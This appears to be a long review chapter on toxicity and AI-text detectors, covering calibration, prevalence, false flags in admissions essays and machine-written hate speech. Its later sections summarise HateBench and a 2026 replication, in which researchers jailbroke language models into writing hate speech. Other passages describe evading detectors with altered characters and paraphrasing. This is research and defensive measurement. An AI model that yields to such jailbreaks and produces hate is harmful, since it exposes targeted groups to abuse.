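Toxicity detectors can become outdated as slang changes, just as synthetic-text detectors can when new generators appear. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) explains that outdated word lists cause both misses and false flags. A list misses slurs invented after it was compiled, and it may flag a word that has since acquired a harmless meaning.

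Coded language is even harder to detect, because it gives existing words a hidden meaning. If members of a forum began using the name of a fruit for an ethnic group, a detector trained earlier would classify their insults as harmless remarks about fruit. Adding the word to a list of flagged terms would also flag people who are talking about the fruit itself.

People who are not abusive also use coded words. Some social media users write "unalive" for "kill" because they fear that a filter will hide any mention of suicide, including messages of support. A detector retrained to treat "unalive" as a sign of harm would flag those supportive messages too.

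Researchers have begun to test how changes in language affect hate speech detection. *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon that records the senses of hateful terms over more than a century, cites several studies in which hate speech classifiers did much worse on text written long before or after their training data. *Hatevolution* (2025) tests 20 prompted language models on hate speech from different years and on newly coined words. A fixed benchmark can't measure the effect of these changes because all its examples come from the period when researchers collected them.

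The targets of abuse can change as well. In *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, Gajewska (2026) tested whether detectors trained on harmful language in general recognize hostility towards women. She fine-tuned two encoders on BAN-PL, a collection of comments from the Polish site Wykop, and tested them on Facebook comments about a controversy involving a well-known woman. She also tested two existing safety classifiers, HerBERT-Guard and Bielik-Guard, both trained on several kinds of harmful content. The table gives F1 scores.

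| Detector | General harmful language | Misogyny |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on BAN-PL | 0.875 | 0.568 |
| HerBERT, trained on BAN-PL | 0.830 | 0.507 |
| Bielik-Guard | 0.875 | 0.632 |
| HerBERT-Guard | 0.749 | 0.686 |
| BERT, trained on misogyny | Not tested | 0.753 |
| HerBERT, trained on misogyny | Not tested | 0.760 |

In the last two rows, the encoders did much better on the misogyny comments after training on similar ones, so the comments were not too hard for them. But the site and topic also changed along with the target, so the drop of about 31 points can't all be due to the difference between general abuse and misogyny.

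Gajewska concludes that broad safety training transfers better than training on general harmful language. HerBERT-Guard's drop of only 6 points supports this, but Bielik-Guard lost 24 points, and its lead over the ordinary BERT could be chance in a test of 174 comments. The labels are also imperfect. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 labelled the comments, and an expert decided only where they disagreed. In a separate check, GPT-5.5 matched an expert's labels on 79 of 100 comments.

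### A detector that changes without notice

Retraining can teach a detector new vocabulary, but it also changes the scores of old texts. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly without version numbers or a list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded language justified the updates, but object that users could not keep using an earlier version or tell when the model had changed. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce them all.

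Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the consequences in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). In February 2023, they used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers give to language models to see whether the models' continuations are toxic. The set's creators had first scored the openings with Perspective before September 2020.

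About 10,000 openings that had counted as toxic no longer did, while 232 changed in the other direction. Pozzobon and colleagues give the net reduction as 49%, but their counts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%. A website that kept its threshold at 0.5 would have flagged only about half as many of these texts. The comparison can't show which scores were closer to human judgment, because nobody labelled the texts again.

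The change also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 models partly by how much toxic text they wrote, using scores that Perspective had given at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output, the share rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd although its share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, which shows that many of the models had similar shares.

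Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers record the date of every score and rescore old texts before comparing them with new ones. They also suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores have changed, the older results need rescoring. Researchers will not be able to rescore texts with Perspective after it closes.

Pangram numbers its versions, so Nakajima and Mizuno could state which one they had tested. But the company retired that version on 30 September 2026, so other researchers can no longer repeat the test.

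### Disguised text

People who know that a detector will check their text may alter it. Changes to spelling or characters can break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens while leaving the text easy for a person to read. This can affect both kinds of detector, because it makes insults and the words that chatbots use often harder to recognize.

Dugan and colleagues altered the machine-written texts in RAID in 11 ways and tested 12 detectors. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts that each of four detectors caught at a false positive rate of 5%.

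| Detector | Unaltered | Altered characters | Misspellings | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 79.6 | 37.7 | 78.0 | 43.5 | 80.3 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 66.2 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| RADAR | 70.9 | 59.3 | 69.5 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 text | 56.7 | 21.3 | 39.5 | 79.4 | 72.9 |

The same alteration can make one detector fail and barely affect another. Paraphrasing even raised the RoBERTa detector's result by 16 points. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing program, a language model from about the same period as GPT-2, made the texts more like the detector's training data. These results date from 2024, and the commercial detectors have changed since then.

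Text normalization undoes some alterations before detection by replacing lookalike letters with ordinary ones and deleting invisible formatting characters. In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) measured how normalization affects Binoculars on 600 machine-written texts from RAID, about 50 for each alteration. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of human texts, which is much stricter than the threshold Dugan and colleagues used.

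| Machine-written texts | Recall before normalization | Recall after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Lookalike letters | 4.2% | 56.3% |
| Invisible characters | 2.0% | 62.0% |
| Paraphrase | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Synonyms | 14.5% | 14.5% |

The altered characters split the texts into 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens, which made them look less predictable and therefore more human. Normalization reversed most of this effect without adding false flags. Binoculars wrongly flagged 7 of 7,521 human texts both before and after. But normalization can't undo paraphrasing or synonym substitution, since those texts contain only ordinary characters. The method also suits English better than some other languages, because Cui and colleagues convert certain Greek and Cyrillic letters to Latin ones, which would corrupt ordinary words in Greek or Russian.

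The paper's own detector combines the normalized Binoculars score with a small classifier for each section of a website, such as reviews or news. This raised recall on paraphrased texts to 56.8% and overall recall from 50.5% to 55.5%.

A fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder caught far more of the texts, 83% overall and 99% of those with altered characters, probably because its training data included the same generators and alterations. It flagged only 7 of the 7,521 human texts. Cui and colleagues still reject it because they could not rule out a false positive rate above 1% in at least one section of the site. A platform that cares more about the overall false positive rate might reasonably choose it, although its recall could fall with an unfamiliar generator or alteration.

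Paraphrasing removes some of the stylistic evidence that a synthetic-text detector needs, but a paraphrased hateful comment can be just as hateful as the original.

Many toxicity detectors would miss hateful text reworded to contain no open insults. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites evidence that encoders separate openly hateful comments from harmless ones well but group implicit hate with the harmless comments. Normalizing the text can't help with this. A detector trained mostly on slurs would need examples of politely worded hate.

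## Thresholds, rare classes and the cost of a false flag

Most detectors return a score, and someone has to decide what to do with it. A score of 0.8 often does not mean there is an 80% chance that the text is toxic or machine-written.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Schnell imagines an instructor whose detector rates an essay "98% AI-generated". The instructor could read this as the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks machine-written.

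A detector is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the texts scoring around 0.8 belong to the target class. Calibration is separate from ranking. Halving every score from a calibrated detector would make it miscalibrated but leave its AUROC unchanged, because the texts would stay in the same order.

Calibration also depends on the mix of texts. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated on that even mix. Among comments scoring 0.8, there are then four toxic ones for every harmless one. On a website where harmless comments are much more common, more of them will reach 0.8 as well. If the two kinds of comment otherwise resemble those in the test set, the odds that a comment with score s is toxic at prevalence π are:

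odds = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

If 10% of a site's comments are toxic, a comment that scores 0.8 has odds of 4 × 1/9, or 0.44, of being toxic, which is a probability of 31%. If only 0.7% are toxic, the probability is 2.7%.

In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) compared Perspective's scores with human judgements. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the 2017 UK general election, and drew 1,000 spread evenly over the range of scores. Five trained annotators labelled each one. Perspective ranked the tweets well, with an AUROC of 0.90, but a score of about 0.7 corresponded to only a 20% chance that most of the annotators would call the tweet toxic.

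By the formula, a prevalence of about 10% would be enough to lower a score of 0.7 to 20%. The annotators' standards also mattered, since one annotator found 12 toxic tweets in the sample and another found 103. A score can therefore be calibrated for one group of people but not for another.

Vidgen and colleagues corrected the scores by fitting a curve that converts each score into the share of tweets the majority found toxic. On tweets they had set aside, this lowered the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for not), from 0.25 to 0.06. With the same correction, even the highest scores from Davidson and colleagues' hate speech classifier corresponded to less than a 40% chance of hate.

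Moderators who only need a cut-off can use an uncalibrated score. Vidgen and colleagues understood that Jigsaw normalized its scores mainly to keep 0.8 useful as a threshold whenever the model changed.

### The arithmetic of rare classes

Prevalence affects flags as strongly as it affects scores. If a detector has recall r and false positive rate f, then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The table applies this to 100,000 texts and a detector that finds 90% of the target class.

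| Prevalence | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 2% | 630 | 1,986 | 24% |
| 20% | 2% | 18,000 | 1,600 | 91.8% |
| 20% | 1% | 18,000 | 800 | 95.7% |
| 0.7% | 0.02% | 630 | 20 | 97% |

The first two rows describe the same detector. Its precision would be 97.8% on a benchmark where half the texts belong to the target class. A buyer could not tell from that result that three quarters of its flags would be wrong on a platform where the class is rare. At a prevalence of 0.7%, the false positive rate has to fall to about 0.63% for half of the flags to be correct.

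The last row requires a false positive rate one-hundredth of the first row's. A rate this low is also hard to verify, because a test on 1,000 texts outside the target class would usually produce no false flags.

### A random day on Twitter

Most hate speech datasets contain a far higher proportion of hate than a platform does, because researchers searched for hateful posts to include. For HATEDAY, Tonneau and colleagues instead drew random samples from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022. They took 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English, 240,000 in total. Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. The hateful share averaged 0.7% and ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

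Tonneau and colleagues measured the detectors by average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. To calculate it, one sorts the texts by score, takes the precision at the position of each hateful text, and averages the results. If the hateful texts in a list rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision is 60%.

Average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets across models, languages and countries, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck's functional tests.

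These three figures are not directly comparable, because a random ordering has an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence. It would score about 69% on HateCheck, where most cases are hateful, and 0.7% on the tweets. The detectors therefore ranked the tweets far better than chance. But the results were still poor for moderators, who have to work at the real prevalence. In every language and country, even the best detector had no threshold at which precision and recall were both above 50%.

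Many of the false flags were offensive tweets that attacked no group. They made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in an average sample and were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful tweets. High-scoring neutral tweets often mentioned someone else's hate speech, as in a question about whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others were replies that might have been hateful but were impossible to judge without the earlier tweets.

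The detectors tended to miss hate against political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", and tweets on which the annotators had disagreed. Detectors did better where the targets in published datasets matched the targets on Twitter (correlation 0.76), while the amount of labelled data had no significant relation to performance. These results come from only 12 samples and are suggestive at best, but they are consistent with the detectors missing political hate, which published datasets rarely cover.

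Tonneau and colleagues also calculated how much hate moderators would catch by reading the highest-scoring tweets first. Reading 1% of all tweets would catch only 20–40% of the hate in most languages and countries. Catching more than 80% would require reading at least 10% of all tweets, which is 5.1 million a day in English.

The samples contained few hateful tweets, from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India, so the results for individual countries are uncertain. The models date from August 2024. Platforms may get better results with their private models and data, such as a user's history.

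*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a larger and more recent study by Tonneau and colleagues, covers 540,000 tweets from the same day, of which only 0.29% were hateful. Much of the difference probably comes from how hate speech is defined, since this study followed Twitter's policy, which did not protect political groups. Most of GPT-5.1's flags on these tweets were wrong, but that model is a year old, and newer ones may do better.

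The best trained detectors still put about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. In a set of 100,000 tweets with 290 hateful ones, the top 3.2% would be 3,200 tweets, about 145 of them hateful. Deleting all 3,200 would remove about 21 non-hateful tweets for every hateful one. But moderators who reviewed them instead would find hateful tweets almost 16 times as often as in a random sample.

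### False positives on text from before ChatGPT

To measure a synthetic-text detector's false positive rate, researchers need texts that they know people wrote. They usually use texts from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to a public policy master's programme in the United States from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline was the day after ChatGPT appeared, so they treated every essay from 2020 to 2022 as human-written. The table shows how many of the 2022 essays and applicants two commercial detectors flagged under stricter and looser rules.

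| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with a flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.6% | 6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 2.8% | 11.9% |

The rates are higher for applicants because each one submits several essays, any of which can be falsely flagged. If the false positive rate per essay is f and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in five essays is 1 − (1 − f)⁵. An f of 2.8% gives 13.2%, close to the actual 11.9%. The chance is much higher for a student who hands in 40 essays over a degree.

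Over all three years, the strict rules flagged an average of 0.8% of applicants with GPTZero and 0.3% with Pangram. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher rate among international applicants, whereas early tests had found a higher rate among second-language writers.

These low rates apply to particular detectors and thresholds. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports false positive rates from under 1% to 100% on one set of academic texts from 2018–2022. The worst results came from simple measures of predictability such as log rank. A detector that flags every text may still rank texts usefully, so the threshold is probably partly at fault.

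The false positive rate also depends on the type of text. Visokay and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark, but the false positive rate was higher on older web pages. The false flags clustered on certain websites, which suggests that page templates had triggered the detector. Pangram falsely flagged one of 5,000 old scientific abstracts, which is good evidence about its false positive rate on abstracts but weaker evidence about its rate on other text.

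Old texts also can't show how often a detector wrongly flags people writing now, because someone who reads chatbot prose every day may pick up its phrases and rhythm. Karr and colleagues leave open whether this raises detectors' scores, and suggest testing detectors on student writing with verified authorship and a history of any AI use.

False positive rates may have been rising before ChatGPT. Under Pangram's looser rule, the share of applicants with a flagged essay rose from 6.3% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2022. Either applicants' writing had changed, or some were already using older writing tools.

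How much this uncertainty matters depends on how many applicants use AI. In 2025, GPTZero's strict rule flagged 56% of applicants. If the false positive rate was still 0.8%, at most one flagged applicant in 70 had written every essay unaided. Even at ten times that rate, about six in seven of the flagged applicants would have used AI. In a programme where hardly anyone used AI, a rate that high would make most flags wrong.

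### Calibration across groups, and passing cases to people

A toxicity detector can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on comments about particular groups. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned a small version of BERT on 160,000 comments from CivilComments and measured the model's expected calibration error. This is calculated by sorting comments into bands by score, finding the gap in each band between the average score and the actual share of toxic comments, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of comments in each band.

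The error was 0.010 for comments that mentioned no identity, compared with 0.087 for mentions of white people, 0.096 for mentions of gay or lesbian people and 0.144 for mentions of Jewish people. A score of 0.85 was therefore less trustworthy on comments that mentioned these groups than on comments that mentioned no identity.

Part of the difference comes from sample size. Only 83 test comments mentioned Jewish people, and Surana used 15 bands, so scores and outcomes would have differed noticeably by chance even with a perfectly calibrated detector. But the error rates differed in the same direction. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector's error rate was 20 percentage points higher for comments mentioning white people than for comments mentioning no identity.

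Surana also tried two training methods meant to protect small groups. Giving more weight to comments from rare groups improved the ranking of harmless comments about identity, but it tripled the calibration gap for comments mentioning white people, from 0.077 to 0.232. The other method, Group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss, removed the differences between groups by making calibration poor for every group.

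Both methods also gave scores above 0.99 to between 1.5% and 4.3% of the harmless comments mentioning white, Muslim, or gay or lesbian people, while the ordinary model gave none of these comments such a score. A website that automatically deleted everything above 0.99 would have deleted none of these harmless comments if it used the ordinary model, even though that model looked less fair on the usual ranking measures.

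Many operators rely on abstention, in which the detector decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to people. Surana measured confidence as the larger of the score and 1 minus the score, so a score of 0.5 is the least confident. When people took over the 30% of comments with the lowest confidence, the ordinary model's error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%.

Abstention helped much less with some groups. On comments mentioning white people, the error rate stayed at least 11 points above that for comments mentioning no identity, because many of the mistakes had confident scores and so were never sent to a person. The annotators may have been closely split on some of these comments, since the labels use a cutoff of half the votes. With Group DRO, the error rate even rose as more comments went to people.

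Before relying on abstention, an operator can test for this problem by having people label a sample of confidently scored comments about each group and counting how many the detector got wrong.

### What a wrong flag costs

How sure an operator should be before acting depends on the cost of each mistake. If acting on a false flag costs F and failing to act on a correct one costs M, acting is worthwhile when the probability p that the flag is correct satisfies:

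p > F / (F + M)

The operator should act above a probability of 50% if a false flag and a miss are equally bad, but only above 99% if a false flag is 99 times as bad. This rule requires a calibrated probability, so treating a raw score of 0.8 as a probability can give a badly wrong answer.

**Large-scale measurement** tolerates many individual mistakes, because nobody is punished and the errors can be subtracted. If a detector flags a share q of all texts, the estimated prevalence is:

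π = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate flags 3% of a collection. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimated prevalence of 1.1%, which can be accurate even though about two thirds of the flags are wrong. But if the false positive rate is really 2.5%, the estimate should be 0.6%, so a half-point error in that rate nearly doubles the result.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, ran Pangram on 19,154 web pages cited by four AI search engines, and it flagged about 16% as AI-generated. The authors treat 16% as a lower bound because Pangram flagged none of 200 human texts from before 2022 but missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. Correcting for those error rates gives 23%. That estimate would be too high if people wrote some of the 105 articles. It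 would also be too high if Pangram sometimes flags human text, and 200 texts without a false flag can't rule out a false positive rate of 1%.

A fixed threshold can also distort counts of toxic messages. One candidate in Vidgen and colleagues' study received two tweets with a Perspective score above 0.8 and ten above 0.7, so the count depended on an arbitrary choice of threshold. Adding up calibrated probabilities avoids that choice. For example, 50 tweets that each have a 20% chance of being toxic should include about 10 toxic ones.

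In comment moderation, a false flag may silence someone who was quoting abuse to object to it, while a miss leaves the abuse in public. How much harm a false flag does depends on what follows it. A mistaken warning does much less harm than a deletion or a ban, and the listed uses of Perspective API include giving feedback to commenters and letting readers filter what they see.

The argument for acting on a flag without human review is that people see a hateful post soon after it appears, and no platform can have moderators read everything. Reading abuse all day can also harm the moderators. Doing nothing is harmful too, since 80% of the hateful tweets in the 2026 study were still online five months later.

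Precision was so low that no detector in that study could remove most hate without also removing a lot of legitimate speech. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend that detectors rank the tweets and people decide. They simulated a system in which three moderators check each tweet, at a rate of 100 tweets an hour and a cost of $20 an hour for English. Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful English tweets would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, the system would prevent only 24.5% of exposure on average across six languages.

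The estimate assumes that moderators act soon after a tweet appears, and it uses likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes as a proxy for exposure. Even so, the cost is low enough to weaken the argument that platforms must choose between automatic deletion and leaving hate online. Automatic action is still reasonable for mild, reversible steps, such as holding a comment until a moderator reads it.

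False flags are most harmful in school discipline, because an accusation can make a student lose a grade or a place at university. Suppose students at a large university write 100,000 essays a year without AI. A false positive rate of 0.1% would lead to 100 false accusations, and a rate of 0.02% would lead to 20.

A correct flag may not prove misconduct either. Schnell distinguishes between judging that a text looks machine-made, working out how it came to exist, and vouching for who wrote it and in what circumstances. A disciplinary panel usually needs the last of these, which a detector can't provide because it only assesses whether the text looks machine-made.

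There is still an argument for giving the detector's result considerable weight, because people who judge essays without one also form suspicions, and banning detectors would leave these less accurate suspicions in place. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to guess which of 100 essays were AI-written. Their guesses had an AUROC of only 0.70, measured against GPTZero's labels. The officers also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected, even after adjustment for the quality of the writing.

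Rereading a flagged text is therefore a better check on a toxicity detector than on a synthetic-text detector. A moderator who reads a flagged comment can apply the platform's definition of hate directly, although other moderators may disagree. A teacher who rereads a flagged essay is mostly guessing about its origin, and will probably guess worse than the detector. To check the flag, the teacher needs evidence from outside the text, such as earlier drafts, an editing log or a conversation with the student about the argument.

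## Machine-written hate speech, and politeness as a sign of machine authorship

Whether a text is toxic and whether a machine wrote it are separate questions, so every text belongs to one of four groups.

| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | An insult under a news story | A student's own essay |
| Written by a language model | A bot's attack on refugees | A chatbot's notice about a meeting |

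These groups are not equally common in training data. Toxicity detectors are mostly trained on comments that people posted online, many of them before chatbots existed, so their training data usually lacks machine-written text. Synthetic-text detectors are trained on both human and machine-written text, but their developers mostly collect essays, news, reviews and scientific abstracts, which contain little abuse. The machine-written half may contain even less, since a model asked for a counterpart to a hateful comment may refuse or tone it down. Toxic machine-written text is probably the rarest group in the training data of both kinds of detector.

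Machine-written hate speech exists. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-4chan, a language model trained on a 4chan message board notorious for racism. Bots running it published 15,000 posts in one day, about 10% of that day's total. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found toxic posts on a social network of language-model agents. Most came from moderately toxic accounts, as in earlier studies of people.

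### How toxicity detectors handle machine-written hate

Shen and colleagues built HateBench to test whether toxicity detectors recognize hate speech written by language models. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four open models six prompts about each of 34 identity groups. Three prompts asked for something negative, and the others were positive or neutral. They sent each prompt on its own and inside two "jailbreaks", instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety training.

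This produced 11,016 outputs, and three of the researchers labelled them using the UN definition of hate speech. After they removed refusals, 7,838 samples remained, of which 3,641 were hateful. About 91% of the hateful samples came from jailbroken models.

They then ran eight detectors on the samples. The table shows the four best detectors' F1 scores, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes. TweetHate is an open detector trained on 13 Twitter datasets, and LFTW is an open detector from Meta. For Perspective, the researchers used the identity attack score.

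| Detector | All machine-written samples | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |

Detectors trained largely on human comments did fairly well on machine-written ones. However, most scores fell sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors are less effective on newer models. They attribute this to GPT-4's text being harder to read, with a more varied vocabulary, and to its containing more swearing. Of GPT-4's harmless samples, 53% contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. One harmless sample used a string of swear words to praise women's ability to multitask, and OpenAI's moderation service classified it as hate.

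Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless samples but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. These figures and the F1 scores imply that it caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful samples and 98% of GPT-4's. Its F1 was therefore lower on GPT-4 because it wrongly flagged more harmless samples.

Even the false flags may be weak evidence of GPT-4's normal behaviour. Both jailbreak prompts included an instruction to swear in every sentence, and GPT-4 may have followed it more faithfully than GPT-3.5 did. TweetHate's score barely changed between the two models, which suggests that text from a newer generator isn't always harder for a toxicity detector to classify.

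Shen and colleagues tested which words influenced the detectors most by replacing one word at a time with a placeholder in 1,000 samples and measuring how much the score changed. They ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times. "Gay" had the most influence on Perspective, TweetHate and OpenAI's service. The next four words for Perspective were "inferior", "burden", "bother" and "weak", and six of its top 15 were names of groups, such as "whites" and "lesbian".

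None of the three lists contains a swear word, which fits poorly with the profanity explanation. However, the method may understate the effect of swearing, because removing one swear word from a sentence with three leaves the other two. Perspective had also correctly classified 98% of the harmless swearing in HateCheck. Since every HateBench prompt asked about an identity group, a swear word near a group's name is a more likely trigger than swearing alone.

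### Machine and human text compared

All four detectors scored lower on human comments than on the machine-written samples as a whole. The two collections differ in much more than authorship, so this result does not show that machine-written hate is easier to detect.

The human comments come from Measuring Hate Speech (MHS), a dataset of posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, where people were replying to each other and often left things unsaid. The language models were answering requests such as "Say something toxic about" a named group, so many of their samples are plain attacks or compliments. Three specialists labelled the machine-written samples, while more than 11,000 crowd workers labelled the human ones on a severity scale that researchers then have to divide into "hateful" and "not hateful".

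The choice of human comments can reverse the result. *PersonaHate* reports that LFTW has an F1 of 79.4% on the machine-written HateBench samples, 66.7% on MHS and 82.3% on the tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues. Machine-written hate therefore looks easier to detect than the human hate in MHS, but slightly harder than that in the tweets.

For a controlled comparison, researchers could have a model write a counterpart to each human comment, with the same target, claim and approximate length. The same annotators would then label both versions without knowing which one the model wrote. Researchers couldn't simply reuse the human comment's label for its counterpart, because a model may soften a comment while rewriting it.

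### What a replication found in 2026

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* repeated the experiment with the same prompts and jailbreaks on the six original models, plus GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and Mistral-Instruct. Each model produced 1,836 outputs.

| Model | Hateful outputs, original study | Hateful outputs, replication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | Not tested | 0 |
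| GPT-OSS | Not tested | 0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Not tested | 1,253 |

Three of OpenAI's models produced no hateful text, which is encouraging, but the test covered only direct requests and two old jailbreaks. The four open models from the original study still produced hundreds of hateful outputs each, so anyone who wants machine-written hate speech can use an open model instead. About 68% of Mistral-Instruct's outputs were hateful, although the model was small and no longer new.

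The researchers had too many outputs to label by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini as a judge. Its labels matched the human labels on 86.4% of the original HateBench samples and 87.6% of 900 new ones. On the original samples, it labeled harmless texts hateful more often (748 times) than it labeled hateful texts harmless (270 times). The zeros in the table are probably still correct, because people checked 100 outputs from each of those three models and found nothing hateful.

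Using a model as the judge also affects the ranking of detectors. OpenAI's newest moderation service had an F1 of 0.838 on the original, human-labelled samples and 0.891 on the new ones, where it ranked first. The researchers suspect this is because the judge is also an OpenAI model. Two systems from the same company may apply similar criteria for what is hateful, in which case part of the score measures their agreement with each other.

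Most of the original findings about detectors held up. On the original samples, TweetHate again scored best, with an F1 of 0.844, and Perspective scored 0.819. Perspective again did much better on GPT-3.5's text than on GPT-4's, with scores of 0.933 and 0.613. These figures exaggerate the difference because they cover only the hateful class. About 72% of GPT-3.5's samples were hateful and 31% of GPT-4's, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.84 on the first and 0.47 on the second. The researchers also chose each detector's threshold to give the best F1 on the samples they were testing, which inflates all the scores.

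The claim that detectors still do worse on newer models such as GPT-5 is overstated. Neither GPT-5-nano nor GPT-OSS produced any hateful samples, so nobody could measure how much hate speech from these models a detector would catch.

### Toxicity as a clue to authorship

If chatbots rarely write toxic text, a synthetic-text detector could treat toxicity as evidence that a person wrote it. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* that a toxicity score can help separate human from machine text.

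The researchers had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. In the standard setting, each model had to answer as a particular user, based on a description that GPT-4o had written from that user's earlier replies. They then trained a BERT classifier on equal numbers of human and machine replies. Its accuracy was at least 85% for every model on every platform.

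The study's headline figure is 70–80%, lower than the 85% for the standard prompt, because it applies to the most convincing imitations of human replies. To produce these, the researchers added ten of the user's own replies to the prompt, retrieved relevant earlier posts and, in some versions, fine-tuned the model. They also had the model write 20 candidates and kept the one most likely to pass as human. Both figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing.

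BERT's decisions are hard to interpret, so Pagan and colleagues also trained a random forest on measurable features, such as word count, emoji count and sentiment. One feature was the toxicity score from toxic-bert, a model from the makers of Detoxify. On all three platforms, this score was among the most useful features for nearly every model. After the extra work on the replies, average word length became the strongest feature. The toxicity score became less important on Bluesky but more important on X and Reddit.

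Feature importance shows that a random forest used the toxicity score, but not whether human or machine-written text scored higher. Other studies suggest that human text usually did. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people trying to spot machine-written Reddit threads often cited excessive politeness and a lack of profanity as signs of machine authorship. *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) compares replies to harmful comments and finds hostile language in 16.0% of the human replies and 6.9% of the machine-written ones.

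Machine text also differs from human text in its kind of politeness. According to *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), language models tend to hedge and avoid imposing even where people would rather be warm. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025), machine-written conversations were more positive than human chats, except that those written by OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did not differ significantly from one of the two collections of human chats.

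Politeness can fail as a sign of machine authorship if the prompt contains toxic examples. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models imitate 1,186 people who discussed the 2024 US election on X. They counted a reply as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.6, which was true of about 5% of the human replies. Very few of the models' replies were toxic when the models were given only a user's political leaning. When they were instead given the user's profile and 30 earlier tweets, but not the leaning, some models wrote toxic replies more often than the real users did, particularly Google's Gemini and Gemma. Most models' replies also tended to be more toxic than the typical tweet in their prompt.

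This leaves some doubt about Pagan and colleagues' result. Their most convincing imitations also came from prompts that contained a user's own replies, and toxicity then became more important for detecting them on X and Reddit. Some of those machine replies may have stood out because they were too rude.

The study has other limits. Eight of the nine models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, the ninth had 70 billion, and all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer and larger models may imitate people better, although the 70-billion-parameter model was no harder to detect than the small ones. Pagan and colleagues also trained their own classifiers, so their result doesn't show that commercial detectors such as Pangram use toxicity as a clue.

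### A rule that misses all machine-written hate

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 human texts, 40% of them toxic, and 1,000 machine-written texts, 2% of them toxic.

| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 400 | 600 |
| Machine | 20 | 980 |

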